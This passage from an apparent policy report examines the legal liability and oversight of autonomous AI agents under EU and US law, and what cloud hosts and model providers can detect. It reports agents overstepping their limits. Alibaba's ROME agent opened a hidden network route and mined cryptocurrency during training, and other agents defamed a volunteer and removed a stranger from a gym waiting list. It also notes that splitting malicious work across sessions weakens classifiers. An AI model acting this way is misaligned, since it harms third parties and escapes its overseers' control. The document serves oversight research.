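Computer-misuse laws mostly punish deliberate conduct. The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise illegal access and interference when someone commits them "intentionally". Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. The main US statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, has several offences with different mental elements. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) covers unintended damage, but only when it results from intentional unauthorised access.

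These laws work well against malicious operators. The person who directed the attack on the European telecommunications company set its targets, and using software to carry out the attack is no defence. Under section 1(2) of the UK Act, the intent need not concern any particular computer, so an operator who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find has the required intent.

Andrew's case would be much harder to prosecute, because he only asked about moving up the waiting list. A prosecutor would have to prove that he meant the agent to do something he had no right to do. In the United States, the defence could also point to the missing check in the gym's booking system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and lawyers could dispute whether an unguarded function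 is off limits.

An operator's legal position gets worse once they know what their agent is doing. Suppose a host forwards an abuse report showing that an agent is breaking into other people's servers, and the operator reads it but leaves the agent running. The report is then evidence that the operator knew about the break-ins, so they cannot plausibly claim that later ones surprised them. It has no such effect if the operator has abandoned the agent and never opens the message.

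Defamation law depends less on intent, though countries differ. In England, a claimant generally does not have to prove that the publisher was at fault, but section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation. In the United States, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) requires some fault, usually at least negligence. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) sets a stricter test for public figures, who must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

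A US defamation claim over MJ Rathbun's post would have to rest on the facts the agent invented, because "gatekeeping" is closer to an opinion than a statement of fact. If the operator really had not read the post, they did not know it was false. But the operator had given the agent a blog and told it to answer critics without checking with the operator first, and a jury could find that careless. Leaving the post online after learning about it would look worse. The operator could try to blame the model's developer for the words, though the operator had chosen the models and let the agent run with its combative "soul" document.

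Negligence looks like the natural claim against a careless operator. A victim has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a type of harm the law compensates. A court could measure the operator's conduct against OpenClaw's approval settings and the official advice on setting up agents. Someone who switched off approvals and handed over administrator passwords would have a weaker defence than someone who followed the guide. In a 2024 essay that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and argue for objective standards of this sort, which would let a court judge the people behind an agent without looking for a state of mind in the software.

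The type of harm is often the obstacle to a negligence claim. Courts in England and the United States readily compensate injury and property damage but are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss between strangers. A court may therefore award nothing for a lost gym place or a day spent answering a hostile blog post. These losses are also small compared with a lawyer's fees.

A victim might bring a claim against the software's maker instead of the operator. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply to agent providers. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not reputational damage. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside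 a commercial activity, which may well describe OpenClaw.

The victim must first find out who runs the agent. In the United States, a person can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order GitHub or a cloud host to hand over account details. But courts protect anonymous speech, and many follow *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision, in requiring evidence for the claim before they will identify a speaker. This can work for a serious loss, but it is slow and expensive, and the agent may keep posting in the meantime.

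### What the Digital Services Act requires of a host

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on companies that carry or store other people's information. It applies to services offered in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 3(g) covers three kinds of "intermediary service": passing information on, storing it temporarily to speed up delivery, and hosting, which means storing information at a customer's request. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, list cloud computing as an example of hosting. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, each service needs to be assessed case by case, based on what it technically does.

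Suppose an agent on a rented server runs a web shop that sells counterfeit shoes. The host has to do very little until somebody complains. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids any general obligation to monitor what customers store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Article 6 protects the host from liability as long as it does not know about the shop, and under recital 22 a general awareness that some customers break the law does not count as knowledge. Under Article 7, a host that chooses to look anyway does not lose this protection merely for looking, provided it acts in good faith.

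A shopper can then send a notice. Article 16, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), requires every host to provide an easy electronic way to do this and to help people include the reasons why the material is illegal, its exact location, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The host must confirm receipt, reach a timely and non-arbitrary decision, and tell the shopper what it decided. The notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal material if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". To keep its protection, the host must then act quickly to remove the material or block access to it.

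A host that loses that protection isn't automatically liable. Under Recital 17, the DSA sets out only when a host cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it can. Hosts can still be fined under the DSA for breaching its procedural rules, for example by having no way to receive notices.

Under Article 17, a host that removes material or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must also tell the customer why, provided it has their contact details. The explanation must set out the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision.

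Public authorities have stronger legal options than private complainants. Articles 9 and 10 of the DSA set conditions for orders to act against specific illegal content and orders to hand over information about a specific customer, but the power to issue them comes from other EU or national law. Article 10 limits an information order to information that the provider already collected to provide its service and that it controls. An authority can therefore obtain a customer's name if the host has it, but the DSA does not require an ordinary host to collect names. Any such duty would come from identity-check laws.

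Article 18 is the only provision in this part of the DSA that requires a host to contact the police without being asked. It applies when a host becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The host must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned. If it cannot tell which country that is, it must inform its own authorities or Europol. A host would probably have to report an agent that was interfering with a hospital's equipment. Fraud, spam and most break-ins would not qualify, so a host that reports those to the police is usually doing so voluntarily.

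The hosting rules in the EU's Digital Services Act suit a web shop, which has an address and can be taken offline, but they are a poor fit for an agent that floods another company's website or tries passwords on its servers. Article 16 covers notices about "specific items of information" and their location, but the victim of an attack has a log showing an internet address and times, and cannot see which file on the rented server is responsible. Article 6 mentions illegal "activity" as well as illegal content, so a good abuse report may still give the host knowledge of the attack. The host could reply that it was only transmitting the attack traffic. Article 4 protects companies that transmit information, even after they learn what it is. A court would have to decide which part of the host's service the complaint concerned.

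Defamation is different because the company storing a post often cannot tell whether it is true. If MJ Rathbun had attacked a volunteer in Germany, a notice about the post might have failed the test in Article 16 for that reason alone.

Several stronger duties apply only to online platforms, such as social networks, that spread information to the public. Article 20 requires them to have an internal complaints system, and Article 23 requires them to temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Recital 13 excludes basic cloud services that merely provide the infrastructure for someone else's site, so a cloud host has no duty under Article 23 to suspend a customer whose agents keep causing trouble. GitHub, where an agent's posts are public, is much closer to a platform than the company renting out the server.

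### Whether a model API counts as hosting

The DSA was drafted before agents like OpenClaw existed, and its examples of intermediary services do not include model APIs. The case against treating a model API as hosting is fairly strong. Article 3 defines hosting as storing information that the customer provides, but a model API mainly processes a request and returns new text produced by the provider's own model. Under Recital 18, the liability protections do not cover information that comes from the provider rather than the customer.

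Parts of the service can still be hosting, because some providers store uploaded files or long conversations at the customer's request. Under recital 15, the DSA applies only to the parts of a business that fall within it, so a single company could be a host for the uploaded files and something else for the answers.

An API provider that is not a host has no Article 6 protection, so it has more reason to worry about what its model writes. But it also has no duty under Article 16 to accept notices from outsiders or under Article 18 to report threats to life. A person harmed by an agent could therefore have a formal way to complain to the company that rents out the server but not to the company whose model generated the agent's actions. If the API is not an intermediary service of any kind, Article 8 does not stop a government from ordering the provider to monitor its customers, although privacy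 law might.

A relay that merely forwards requests resembles a carrier under Article 4. That article protects carriers only if they do not select the receiver, and an aggregator that automatically picks the model for each request arguably selects the receiver.

### How US law differs

US law gives hosts broader protection than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Act provides that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from somebody else. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues after a service receives a complaint, so a US host that ignores a notice about a defamatory page is usually not liable, while a European host that does the same may lose its protection. Section 230(c)(2) separately protects companies that restrict objectionable material in good faith,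 so a US host that removes the page also faces little legal risk.

The protection does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual-property claims. To be protected from copyright claims under 17 U.S.C. 512, a host must remove infringing material after a valid notice and have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A photographer whose picture an agent copied may therefore have more influence over a US host than a shopkeeper whose website the agent knocked offline.

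Model API providers are less sure of protection under Section 230. The law does not rule out liability for content that providers or users "developed themselves", according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. A model's answer looks more like the provider's own content than a stored web page does. The same limit weakens an operator's defence, because Section 230 protects a user against claims over information from another "person or entity", and an agent is neither.

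18 U.S.C. 2258A requires hosts, and very probably API providers, to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The law applies to "remote computing services", a term that covers computer processing as well as storage, so a model API fits it more easily than it fits the DSA's definition of hosting.

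Congress strengthened this duty in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), which added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to what providers must report. Providers must now preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. The maximum fine for a first failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and to $600,000 for smaller ones. The largest providers can be fined up to $1 million for later failures.

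Even under this law, providers are expressly not required to monitor users or scan their files (Section 2258A(f)). A provider that never looks may never acquire the knowledge that triggers the duty. The law also does not cover the kinds of harm in most of the reported agent incidents, such as break-ins, spam and harassment of adults.

### Laws aimed at AI developers

The newest AI laws in the United States mostly apply to the companies that develop models, rather than to the people who run agents or the cloud providers that host them. California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic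 risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act will apply the same revenue threshold from January 2027 and require reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first to require annual independent audits of large developers.

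None of these laws applies to a person who rents a server and installs an agent, a company that only rents out the server, or a reseller that offers other companies' models without training any. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly large enough to be covered, but their duties concern severe risks from their models. A false blog post about one volunteer is far too minor for a state to expect a report.

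Europe has comparable rules for developers of the most capable models. Under the AI Act's voluntary code of practice, these developers assess four named risks, including cyber attacks and loss of control, and test how their models behave when connected to tools. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code's requirements for preventing deliberate misuse go far beyond the Act's. They also point out that a model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools and accounts. On a private server, often only the hobbyist running the agent knows the full configuration, and the Act exempts that hobbyist.

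China has looked at OpenClaw more directly. Gizmodo, citing the *New York Times*, reported in 2026 that the software had spread widely there and that security concerns had led regulators to look for ways to introduce protections. Those protections were still under consideration, so the report does not show that operators or hosts had a new legal duty.

### Should intermediaries have to do more?

One argument for stricter duties is that a host can switch off a server in minutes, while the victim may not learn who rents it. Criminal law does not deter operators who expect to stay anonymous or who have forgotten about the agent. The existing rules also give companies a reason not to look for problems, because a European host is not liable for what it doesn't know about and a US provider has to report only what it finds. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that regulators cannot oversee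 continuously acting systems well through occasional checks, and that spreading responsibility over many companies tends to leave gaps.

Privacy is the most serious objection to making companies search. Most operators have done nothing wrong, and under a general duty to read their agents' requests to models, companies would inspect millions of people's correspondence to find a few abusers. In the United States, judges may also treat a company that the government compels to search as an arm of the state, and evidence it found without a warrant may become unusable. Section 2258A avoids some of that risk because it doesn't require companies to search.

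Stricter liability would also encourage companies to cut off lawful customers. A host earns only a few dollars a month from a small server, so the cheapest response to a doubtful complaint is to close the account. Google reportedly froze a customer's whole cloud account over an OpenClaw test, a much heavier penalty than removing a single post. Recital 26 of the DSA calls for safeguards against unjustified removal and for automated tools with as few errors as possible. However, a customer of a basic cloud host gets only an explanation under Article 17 and the option of going to court, because the right to an internal complaint applies only to platforms.

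New duties would be hardest on small hosts. The DSA already excuses companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets from annual transparency reports (Article 15), and excuses platforms of that size from most of the platform rules (Article 19). But Articles 16 to 18 have no such exception, so a five-person hosting company must handle notices, explain its decisions and report threats to life just as Amazon must. Requiring round-the-clock monitoring as well could push such companies out of the market, while determined abusers could move to hosts that ignore the law. Recital 20 denies the DSA's protection to a host that deliberately works with customers on illegal activity, but authorities would still have to enforce that against a company that may be on another continent.

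These objections are strongest against a duty to monitor and much weaker against duties that begin with a credible report. Legislators could require hosts to accept an internet address and a log as a valid notice, forward the complaint to the customer and preserve the relevant records for a fixed time. None of this would involve reading anybody's messages in advance. Preserving records would fill a gap in the DSA, because an order under Article 10 covers only information that the host still has. It would also reduce privacy somewhat, because false complaints would cause hosts to keep innocent customers' records for longer. Small hosts would need staff to sort the complaints.

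## What cloud hosts can see, from internet scans and host records

A cloud host can learn something about the agents on its machines without waiting for a complaint. It can scan its own network from outside, as security companies scan the whole internet, and it keeps records of what each customer rents and uses. The published scans of OpenClaw count control panels that operators left open to the internet, which is a poor measure of harm. A host's records cover every customer, but they show how busy a machine is and rarely what it is doing.

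### How a scan finds agent software

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to scan them all. The program tries to connect to each address on a chosen port, a number that distinguishes one network service from another on the same machine. If something answers, the program requests a page as a browser would and stores the reply. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that has collected such replies since 2015 so that researchers can search them without running their own scans.

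Scanners detect OpenClaw by its control panel, a web page where the operator manages the agent. By default, the panel uses port 18789 and accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Scanners can therefore find it only if an operator has opened it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake.

The number of panels found depends heavily on how the searcher recognises them. For its report *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), Hunt.io tried several methods on the same collection of scans. A search for the panel's page title on any port found 17,590 copies. Searches that compared the page's code or technical headers with known copies found between 6,801 and 8,260, mainly because Hunt.io restricted them to two ports. Only 47 per cent of the panels found by title were on port 18789. About half were on ports 80 and 443, which ordinary websites use.

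### The counts from January to July 2026

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed copies of OpenClaw rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. Censys searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which carried the software's earlier names, so it missed anyone who had already installed the renamed version. Three days later, Hunt.io found the title "OpenClaw Control" on 8.8 per cent of the panels it found.

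In February SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other organisations' security, counted 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances on 28,663 addresses. One address can serve several instances on different ports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the total was still rising, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the addresses were spread over 76 countries. SecurityScorecard also runs a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes (*How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*). Penligent, a security company, lists later press reports that put the total at 135,000 and then at more than 220,000.

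In late March, two people searched Censys's data within days of each other and got results that differed by a factor of eight. Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, ran a live search during an interview and found "almost half a million" OpenClaw instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found 63,070 on 31 March. That search was limited to four ports and to machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw and had seen since the previous day. Maor's quoted remarks don't give his search terms, so it is hard to tell what his figure covers. A research paper on classifying agents, *ASTELD* (2026), nevertheless repeats it.

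The latest count, from Censys's annual report, is more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, based on data from July (Sabin 2026, *Companies are building with AI*).

| Date (2026) | Source | What the search counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages with either of two earlier titles | 21,639 |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | Pages with any of three titles, on any port | About 17,500 |
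| Early February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Exposed instances found by its own scan | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |
| Late March | Maor, in Claw Times | A live Censys search, terms not given | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Recently seen copies on four ports, in Censys data | 63,070 |
| July | Censys, in Sabin | Exposed control panels | More than 54,000 |

These figures cannot be combined to show a trend. CyberDesserts compares its own count of 63,070 panels with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and reports a fall of about 53 per cent in six weeks, but the two companies scan differently, and nearly all the panels CyberDesserts counted were on port 18789. If that port still accounted for 47 per cent of panels, as in Hunt.io's data, a search of every port would have found roughly 130,000, eliminating most of the fall. Interest in the software may well have declined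 later. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that work on OpenClaw's code and the creation of new add-ons were both falling from their spring peaks by the end of its study period in June.

Totals also depend on how long a scanner keeps old results. Cloud hosts reassign addresses, so an operator who rebuilds a server several times can be counted several times if the total includes last month's replies. Counting only recent replies avoids this but misses machines that were off during the scan. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* reports the largest total, 605,904, but does not explain how it was calculated.

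Even Censys's own counts changed between the preview and the final version of its annual report. The preview counted more than 294,000 addresses exposing AI tools of all kinds, up from about 183,000 in October 2025 (Censys, 2026). *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) gives the final figures as 267,915 and 164,088. Both totals fell by about a tenth, but the growth rate barely changed, from 61 to 63 per cent. A series from one scanner is therefore better evidence of growth than of the number of machines.

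### Where the exposed copies run

Most of the copies that scanners find are on commercial cloud machines. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found that 98.6 per cent belonged to hosting companies. DigitalOcean had 35 per cent, Alibaba Cloud 26 per cent and Tencent 12 per cent. The United States had 36 per cent, China 26 per cent, and Germany and Singapore between 6 and 7 per cent each.

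Other scans ranked a similar group of countries in a different order. Censys put the United States first, then China and Singapore, and found at least 30 per cent of copies on Alibaba Cloud. SecurityScorecard put China ahead of the United States. By the end of March, three Chinese companies hosted about half of the copies that CyberDesserts found: around 14,000 with Tencent, 12,000 with Alibaba and 5,400 with Baidu. At the time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw.

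The country listed for a server is where the machine is, which may not be where the operator lives. Some of the Alibaba machines in Hunt.io's sample were in the United States, and someone in Brazil can easily rent a server in Frankfurt. To get the operator's name, police need to know which company rents out the machine and which country's courts can order that company to disclose it, so the host is usually more useful to know than the server's country.

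Home routers normally block incoming connections, so the scan would miss copies of OpenClaw running on laptops or Raspberry Pis at home. Hunt.io infers from the 98.6 per cent that most people who run OpenClaw deliberately install it on servers, but the scan cannot support that conclusion without counting home installations.

Because three companies hosted about three-quarters of the addresses in Hunt.io's sample, warning many of the exposed operators would be inexpensive. Each company could scan its own network and email the customers whose panels were open. Hunt.io suggests that hosts' abuse departments should do this. Many careless operators would probably welcome the message, and sending it requires no access to their data.

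### Exposed panels and harmful agents

An exposed panel shows only that somebody installed the software and left a page reachable, not that the agent is active, has a working model key or has ever harmed anyone. Most of the pages that Censys found also required a secret token to use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 of its 40,214 instances, about 1.4 per cent, to earlier security breaches. Those breaches were associated with the machines, which doesn't mean that the agents caused harm.

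Krebs on Security warned that the owner of an exposed panel may also be an intruder's victim. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of open panels in January. By messaging an agent through its chat page, the researcher gained full control of the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

Scans also miss agents whose operators took more care. An agent can run without accepting outside connections, because it makes its own connections to the model and to the websites where it works. OpenClaw's documentation recommends reaching the panel through an encrypted tunnel, and Censys notes that many operators reportedly use a similar service from the network company Cloudflare. The scan counts include neither set-up. If an operator closes the port, the agent keeps running but is missing from the next scan. Scans for panels also miss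 home-made scripts, which don't have one.

A scan is more informative when combined with evidence of behaviour. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that reports security problems to network owners, scans daily for 15 programs that use AI agents to find and attack weaknesses in computers. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) counted about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November, around 70 per cent of them copies of one program, ARTEX. Security teams use some of these programs lawfully to test their own systems, so Shadowserver does not treat every copy as malicious.

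But Shadowserver also runs honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate visitor has a reason to contact. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses running these programs sent traffic to the decoys. That equals about 2 per cent of the number of exposed copies, although the two counts cover different periods. A host that subscribes to Shadowserver's free daily reports receives the lists of exposed copies and honeypot visitors on its own network. It would have good reason to question customers on the honeypot list, but much less reason to suspect everyone with an exposed copy.

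### What a host's own records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest published account of what hosts can observe, but it predates OpenClaw. It examines whether cloud companies could help governments oversee the training of the most powerful AI models. The researchers read the privacy policies of large and small hosts, interviewed staff at several, and sorted the available data into five kinds. The table shows their findings alongside what a host could learn from each kind of data about a small server that runs an agent and calls a remote model.

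| Kind of data | Finding in 2024 | For a small server running an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, card and login addresses | Hosts already collect them, but customers can falsify many | Whom to contact, if the details are genuine |
| Billing records, such as type of machine and hours of use | Hosts already collect them, and customers can hardly alter them | A cheap server that stays on all month |
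| Data on a cluster of machines, such as power use and traffic between them | Hosts already collect them | Very little, as there is only one small machine |
| Data on a single machine, such as how hard its AI chips are working | Some hosts collect them | Low processor use with short bursts |
| The customer's code and data | Hosts typically cannot inspect them, by design | The prompts, transcripts and instructions, which the host does not see |

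Much of this still applies, but the purpose has changed. The 2024 proposals built on a US executive order that required reports on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The paper concentrated on customers who rent tens of thousands of AI chips and left out almost everyone else, including a private operator with a $5 server. Whether hosts should at least verify such a customer's name is a question for identity-check rules.

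Heim and colleagues found good evidence that a host can recognise AI work without reading the customer's data. In one experiment they cite, a program used measurements from AI chips to tell apart ten designs of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice. The method fails for an agent that calls a remote model, because the AI chips that run the model are in the model provider's data centre.

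A host can learn the most about such an agent from its network traffic. The host carries every connection to and from the server and can log the addresses, ports, times and amounts of data. Encryption hides the contents but leaves the destination address, and often the website's name, visible. Some harm is obvious from these records. A server that floods a shop's website sends far more traffic than usual, and one that guesses passwords contacts thousands of login pages in quick succession.

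Other kinds of harm leave no such pattern. When MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, its host could have seen at most an encrypted connection to GitHub, like those programmers routinely make. Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list with one valid request. In such cases, the host depends on outside complaints to learn that a connection did harm. Most hosts accept complaints, but bulletproof hosts make a business of ignoring them.

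Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible" and found that hosts already do it widely. But a host could not stop one particular AI system and leave the customer's other programs running without looking at the customer's code or data. Without that access, a host that suspects one agent on a server that also runs the customer's shop must either switch off both or leave both on.

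### Why an agent looks like light server use

An agent that calls a remote model spends much of its time waiting for replies. The server's processor is busy only when the agent opens a web browser, runs a program or tests code. Backups, web scrapers and automated software tests produce similar bursts of processor use.

The amount of data is also unremarkable. At 5 million tokens a day and roughly four characters a token, the very active agent in *Signals in the Noise* would receive about 20 megabytes of text a day. The real traffic could be many times greater, because the software resends the conversation with every call and the data format adds more. But hosts often include around a terabyte of traffic a month with a small server, and a modest website with photographs could easily use more than the agent.

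Activity at three in the morning is a useless clue on a rented server, unlike on an office computer, because people rent servers so that programs can run at night. Bollinger and colleagues also rate continuous activity as a weak sign, but their reason is that people and programs can easily imitate it.

Hosts may struggle to detect unusual activity automatically. A security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues, who had worked on such systems for servers and browsers, said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. Another interviewee thought it pointless to distinguish agents from humans by their technical traces and recommended watching for harmful behaviour from either. That suits cloud hosts, whose existing tools look for spam, traffic floods and break-ins without having to identify agents.

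A host can sometimes recognise agent software from the internet addresses that customers' servers look up. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes finding OpenClaw on customers' computers from lookups of openclaw.ai, with further lookups showing which models it may use. A host that runs the lookup service for its customers' servers could see the same requests and learn which customers probably use OpenClaw, nearly all of them lawfully. It could then warn them about a newly discovered flaw in the software.

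### Two cases in which monitoring caught something

The clearest example of a cloud company's tools catching an agent is in *Let It Flow*, a technical report from Alibaba researchers released at the end of 2025. They were training an experimental agent model called ROME on Alibaba's own cloud when its managed firewall, which checks traffic against security rules, raised a series of serious alerts about the training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

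The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alerts recurred across several training runs, the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a hidden route from a server to an outside address and diverted chips from training to mining, though neither was part of any task it had been given.

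The firewall flagged the agent's activity because mining and probing are kinds of abuse with known patterns, but its alerts didn't show that an agent was responsible. The researchers needed the training logs to establish that, and they had those logs because they were also the operator. For a private agent on a rented server, the equivalent logs are on the customer's disk, where the host doesn't normally look. A malicious operator is unlikely to share them, but a careless one might if the host forwarded the alert and asked.

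Amazon, the largest cloud host, published a report in February 2026 on the Russian-speaking attacker who broke into FortiGate devices, but said it had not seen its own cloud used in the campaign. Its threat researchers came across a server elsewhere that held the attacker's tools. The attacker had left other files open on the same server, including attack plans written by AI, settings stolen from victims' devices and the source code of his programs. Amazon could describe his use of AI in detail because it read those files.

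The case is good evidence that a large host with a research team can find attackers on the open internet and warn others. We learn little from it about whether a host can use billing and traffic records to spot a malicious agent among its own customers. In the ShinyHunters case, where an attacker did rent ten Amazon machines, the published account of the discovery came from Anthropic, the model provider.

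### Traffic to model providers as a warning sign

Bollinger and colleagues claim that traffic to model providers is the most reliable sign currently available. They base this largely on one of the four specialists interviewed for their infrastructure chapter, a cybersecurity director who argued that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, which few private people own.

The argument is sound within its scope, but the paper's further suggestion that outsiders could monitor this traffic without privileged access is doubtful for a privately rented server. A stranger can scan the server for open ports but can't normally see which addresses it contacts. The host and the networks that carry the server's traffic can see those addresses, so this kind of monitoring is mainly a tool for hosts and network operators.

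The larger difficulty is that many lawful customers produce the same traffic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 4 million developers had built something with the company's services, and OpenAI is only one provider. Internet scans give a rough lower bound on how many such customers rent servers. Hinton reports that Censys found 113,926 exposed copies of n8n, a program that automates office tasks and can connect them to AI models. Many of these copies, though not all, call a model, and n8n is one of 44 AI-related products that Censys counted.

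Suppose 100,000 of a host's servers call model providers and 100 of those run harmful agents. A rule that flagged every such server would be right once in a thousand. A detector that judged both groups correctly 95 per cent of the time would catch 95 of the harmful agents but also flag 4,995 harmless servers. Only about one flag in 54 would be right, so a host that suspended every flagged server would drive away many innocent customers who use AI.

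Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that this traffic is now so common among legitimate developers that its volume alone is not a reliable signal, and that unusual patterns stand out only when their scale or timing is extreme. Their claim is more convincing about where capable agents can be observed than about how to identify the dangerous ones. It also fails for an operator who runs an open-weight model on the same machine, though the specialists thought models on ordinary home computers were still poor at reasoning.

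The traffic is more useful once something else has drawn attention to a server. If a machine that has served a bakery's website for three years begins calling a model every few minutes, it may have been hijacked, and its owner would probably want to know. After a credible abuse report, the host's connection log can also show which model provider the server was contacting when the harm occurred. Hugging Face lacked that information in July 2026, when it could not tell which company's model was behind the intrusion. The host could give the provider an address and a time, and the provider could look for the matching account and the text of its requests. If the operator bought access through an aggregator, the log would show only the aggregator, and investigators would have to ask the aggregator next.

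## What model API providers detect and stop, from their own records

A model API provider can recognise some kinds of harm that a cloud host can't, because it handles the text in which an agent plans its next step. In the MJ Rathbun case, for example, a provider's model probably generated the text of the attack, which the host carried to GitHub in encrypted form. The best evidence of what providers catch is the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on customers they have cut off, although the companies choose which cases to include.

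### What a provider can and cannot see

Every request is tied to an account, so the provider can study a customer's habits as well as the text. Anthropic says it sometimes finds propaganda campaigns while people are still choosing targets and writing material, whereas social media companies usually find them once the posts are circulating. Requests can also reveal who customers are and how they work. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed the group's security precautions.

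A model provider can't see what happens after work leaves its systems. Anthropic relies on public reporting and other companies' data to find out whether a campaign reached anyone. In one case, it could read the dashboards of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which showed millions of views, but it could not check the numbers. The provider of an agent's model has the same problem because it can't see the server the agent runs on or any requests the agent sends to a rival provider.

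Even a full transcript can look harmless. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that advertised human companionship. Over two weeks, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The standing instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that paying users were being deceived.

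The account on record can also belong to someone other than the person running the agent. According to Anthropic, its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and passed off the answers as its own Kimi model's. Someone running an agent on Kimi at the time may have been using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic's records would have linked that agent to a fake account, while Moonshot would have held the real customer's details.

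### From an automated flag to a ban

Most monitoring starts with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that score text for signs of prohibited use), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images). People then review some of what these tools flag.

Some classifiers act on a single request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block work such as developing ransomware as soon as a customer asks for it. Security professionals can apply for access to riskier functions that both attackers and defenders use. Other tools flag an account for closer investigation. The provider can then warn the customer, suspend the account or close it, and decides separately whether to refer the case to the police.

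Investigations also start with tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian fraud ring that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. These informants had their own investigators and knew which company to contact. Most victims of an agent lack both, although researchers have tested ways of planting a traceable phrase for the provider to find.

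Classifiers have more trouble when work is split into parts. One Iranian customer wanted malware for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed less consistently when the customer spread the work over several small sessions. Agent software can divide up a job similarly, so the provider may need to examine a series of requests to recognise the job's purpose.

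### Banned accounts and successful appeals

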